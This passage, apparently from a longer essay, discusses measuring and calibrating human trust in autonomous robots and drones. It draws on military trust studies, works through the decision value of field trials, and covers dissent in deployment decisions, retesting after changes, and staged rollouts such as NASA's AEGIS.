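The most recent programme, described in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), set out to measure calibrated trust specifically. It included six events with 114 soldiers, from tabletop exercises to live fire with drones and an armed four-legged robot. In one exercise, soldiers answered questionnaires before training, after training, and after each of two stages of mock combat. The researchers wrote their own questions because existing questionnaires seemed too general for weapons, but in a statistical analysis of the answers, the questions did not group together as expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure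 of trust".

In one of their live-fire events, eighteen soldiers worked in three groups whose drones performed with varying success. This design could show whether trust follows a robot's real performance. The event ended when all three drones broke, and the researchers were still analysing the programme's data when they published.

Simulation allows tighter control. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 people direct four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors. Only five had operated drones before. The software suggested routes, and every three minutes it switched between good and poor suggestions without warning. Participants could update a trust rating at any time, and they behaved more trustingly when they reported more trust. Ratings given this way may match behavior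 better than a questionnaire at the end would, because people give them while making the decisions. But reported trust and trusting behavior could both be high during a run of bad suggestions, so their agreement doesn't show that trust was calibrated.

None of these projects collected forecasts that anyone could score. Reports can also make higher trust sound like a success in itself. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* states that crews in a simulation with West Point cadets "demonstrated trust and cohesion". A rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time. If a demonstration raises operators' estimate of its chance of success from 70% to 90%, it has made an accurate forecast 20 percentage points too high.

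### What is a test worth?

Trials take time and money, so a team needs a way to decide whether to run them. Suppose its robot is either good, with a 95% chance of completing a mission, or poor, with a 60% chance. Success is worth 10, a failed mission that loses the robot is worth −30, and keeping the robot at home is worth 0. Deploying a good robot is then worth 8 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30), and deploying a poor one is worth −6.

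A team that is 80% sure its robot is good expects to gain 5.2 by deploying at once. It could instead run ten trials under mission conditions and deploy only after eight or more successes. A good robot passes this test 98.8% of the time and a poor one 16.7% of the time, so the team expects:

0.8 × 0.988 × 8 − 0.2 × 0.167 × 6 = 6.1

The trials are therefore worth about 0.9, before subtracting what they cost. The gain comes almost entirely from keeping poor robots at home.

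A team that is 99% sure expects a payoff of 7.86 from deploying at once. It would need stronger evidence to change its mind, so its best rule is to deploy after seven or more successes. It expects the trials to add only about 0.03 to the payoff, so it will skip them if the staff time they take is worth 0.2.

Suppose the second team is overconfident, and only 80% of robots like this one are good. The trials would actually have been worth about 0.7 to the team, even with its more lenient rule. Overtrust therefore makes the trials look worthless, even though they would correct it. Extreme undertrust has the same effect, as the last row of this table shows.

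| Confidence that the robot is good | Best choice without trials | Deploy after | Gain from ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Deploy, worth 7.86 | 7 or more successes | 0.03 |
| 80% | Deploy, worth 5.2 | 8 or more | 0.93 |
| 50% | Deploy, worth 1.0 | 9 or more | 2.5 |
| 20% | Stay at home | 9 or more | 1.2 |
| 1% | Stay at home | 10 | 0.01 |

Of the first two teams, the 80% team has good reason to test and the 99% team apparently has none. Asking only for the chance of mission success would hide this difference, because the 80% team would say 88% and the 99% team about 95%, and they would seem to agree.

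A team can check what its confidence is based on. A team that starts at even odds would need ten successes in ten trials to become 99% sure that this robot is good, so a team that already claims to be 99% sure should be able to point to a record about that strong. Before it cancels a test, the team should also calculate the test's value using the confidence level of its most doubtful qualified member.

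The example assumes that the trials match the mission and that nobody loses the robot during them. If the trials are easier than the mission, a poor robot will pass more often and the test will be worth less than the table suggests.

### Who should decide, and what happens to dissent?

As with Autosub3, the people who estimate the risk should not also decide how much risk is acceptable. In the example above, deployment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 75%. That threshold follows from the values of 10 and 30, which the robot's owner should set.

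Hobbs and colleagues describe how each group faces different risks. Operators answer for the mission and suffer if it fails. Engineers answer for the design, and managers for the programme's wider goals and budget. Each may have a reason to skew an estimate, so the owner should hear from all of them. Under a scale for machine-learning systems that the same paper summarises, a panel representing everyone with a stake decides whether to deploy. A panel can bring out objections, but one named person should still be responsible for the final decision, because otherwise each member may assume that somebody else has checked the risk.

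Averaging the estimates can hide an important objection. If two operators put the chance of success at 95% and a third puts it at 60%, the average is 83%, which is enough to deploy. But the third operator may know about a worn motor. The record should therefore include each operator's estimate, the reason for it and the evidence that would change it. The third operator might write, "60%, because the left motor overheated twice last week; I would say 90% after an hour's run at full load." The team can then run that test before deciding whether to deploy.

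The person who decides should write down why they overruled a dissenter. Over several missions, the team can score the dissenters as well as the majority.

### When to test again

A spacecraft design normally has to pass its qualification tests only once unless someone changes it. Autonomous software changes often, and the machine-learning scale is much stricter about changes. Any change sends the system back to level 7 of 9, where a team tests it in specific scenarios. Taken literally, this rule would require new field robot trials even after a spelling correction on the display. A more practical rule is to list before the mission which tests each type of change requires.

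| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| New route-planning or control software | Repeat the driving trials, including those with faults |
| New wheel, motor or sensor | Repeat the trials that depend on that part |
| Ground, weather or task outside the tested range | Run new trials there and collect new forecasts |
| New operators | Have them forecast and drive before they rely on the old scores |
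| Higher cost of losing the robot | Make the decision again with the existing results |

For the last row, the team needs no new trials because the robot has not changed. Suppose the robot is now carrying the only copy of its data, so losing the robot would count as a loss of 90 instead of 30. The team would need a 90% chance of success to justify deployment. The team that was 80% sure its robot was good, and so expected success 88% of the time, should now keep it at home or run more trials.

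After a small software update, a team could repeat a fixed set of ten trials and investigate the update if fewer than eight succeed. This check has an 83% chance of catching a drop in the success rate from 95% to 60%, but only an 18% chance of catching a drop from 95% to 85%.

### When waiting costs more than testing

A team should sometimes deploy a robot it is unsure about, because a survivor may run out of air or the sea ice may close before the trials are finished. Suppose the delay from each trial lowers the mission's value by 0.1. For the team that is 80% sure, ten trials would lose 1.0 to delay and gain 0.93, so they are not worth running. Five trials would lose 0.5 and gain 0.65 if the team deployed after four or more successes. If each trial lost 0.2, no fixed number of trials would gain more than it lost, and the team should deploy at once.

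Testing is also worth less when there is less to lose. If a mission has already met its goals and the loss of the robot counts as only 5, deploying even the poor robot is worth 4 on average. No test result could change the decision to deploy, so the trials are worth nothing. This helps to explain why space agencies often try new autonomy late in a mission. NASA first sent AEGIS, software that lets a rover choose rocks to study, to Opportunity in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years. After trials on Opportunity and then Curiosity, NASA made AEGIS part of Perseverance's main mission.

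The AEGIS team also reduced the risk by letting the software do more at each stage. At first it planned an observation without carrying it out, so that people could check its choices, an approach often called shadow mode. A rover team could ask operators to forecast how many of the software's proposed routes the drivers would accept, then score the forecasts without risking the rover. But the team would learn only whether the routes looked sensible, because the rover would never drive them.

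In Chile's Atacama Desert, a European Space Agency team gave an autonomous rover harder tasks over several days as the rover continued to perform as expected. Starting gradually lets a team begin useful work before it has finished testing, as long as it can still stop or recover the robot at each stage. The team should write down beforehand what result would make it stop, because several good days can make the next step look safer than it is. Even a rescue crew with no time for trials can write down the probability that the robot will succeed before sending it in, then score that estimate against the outcome.
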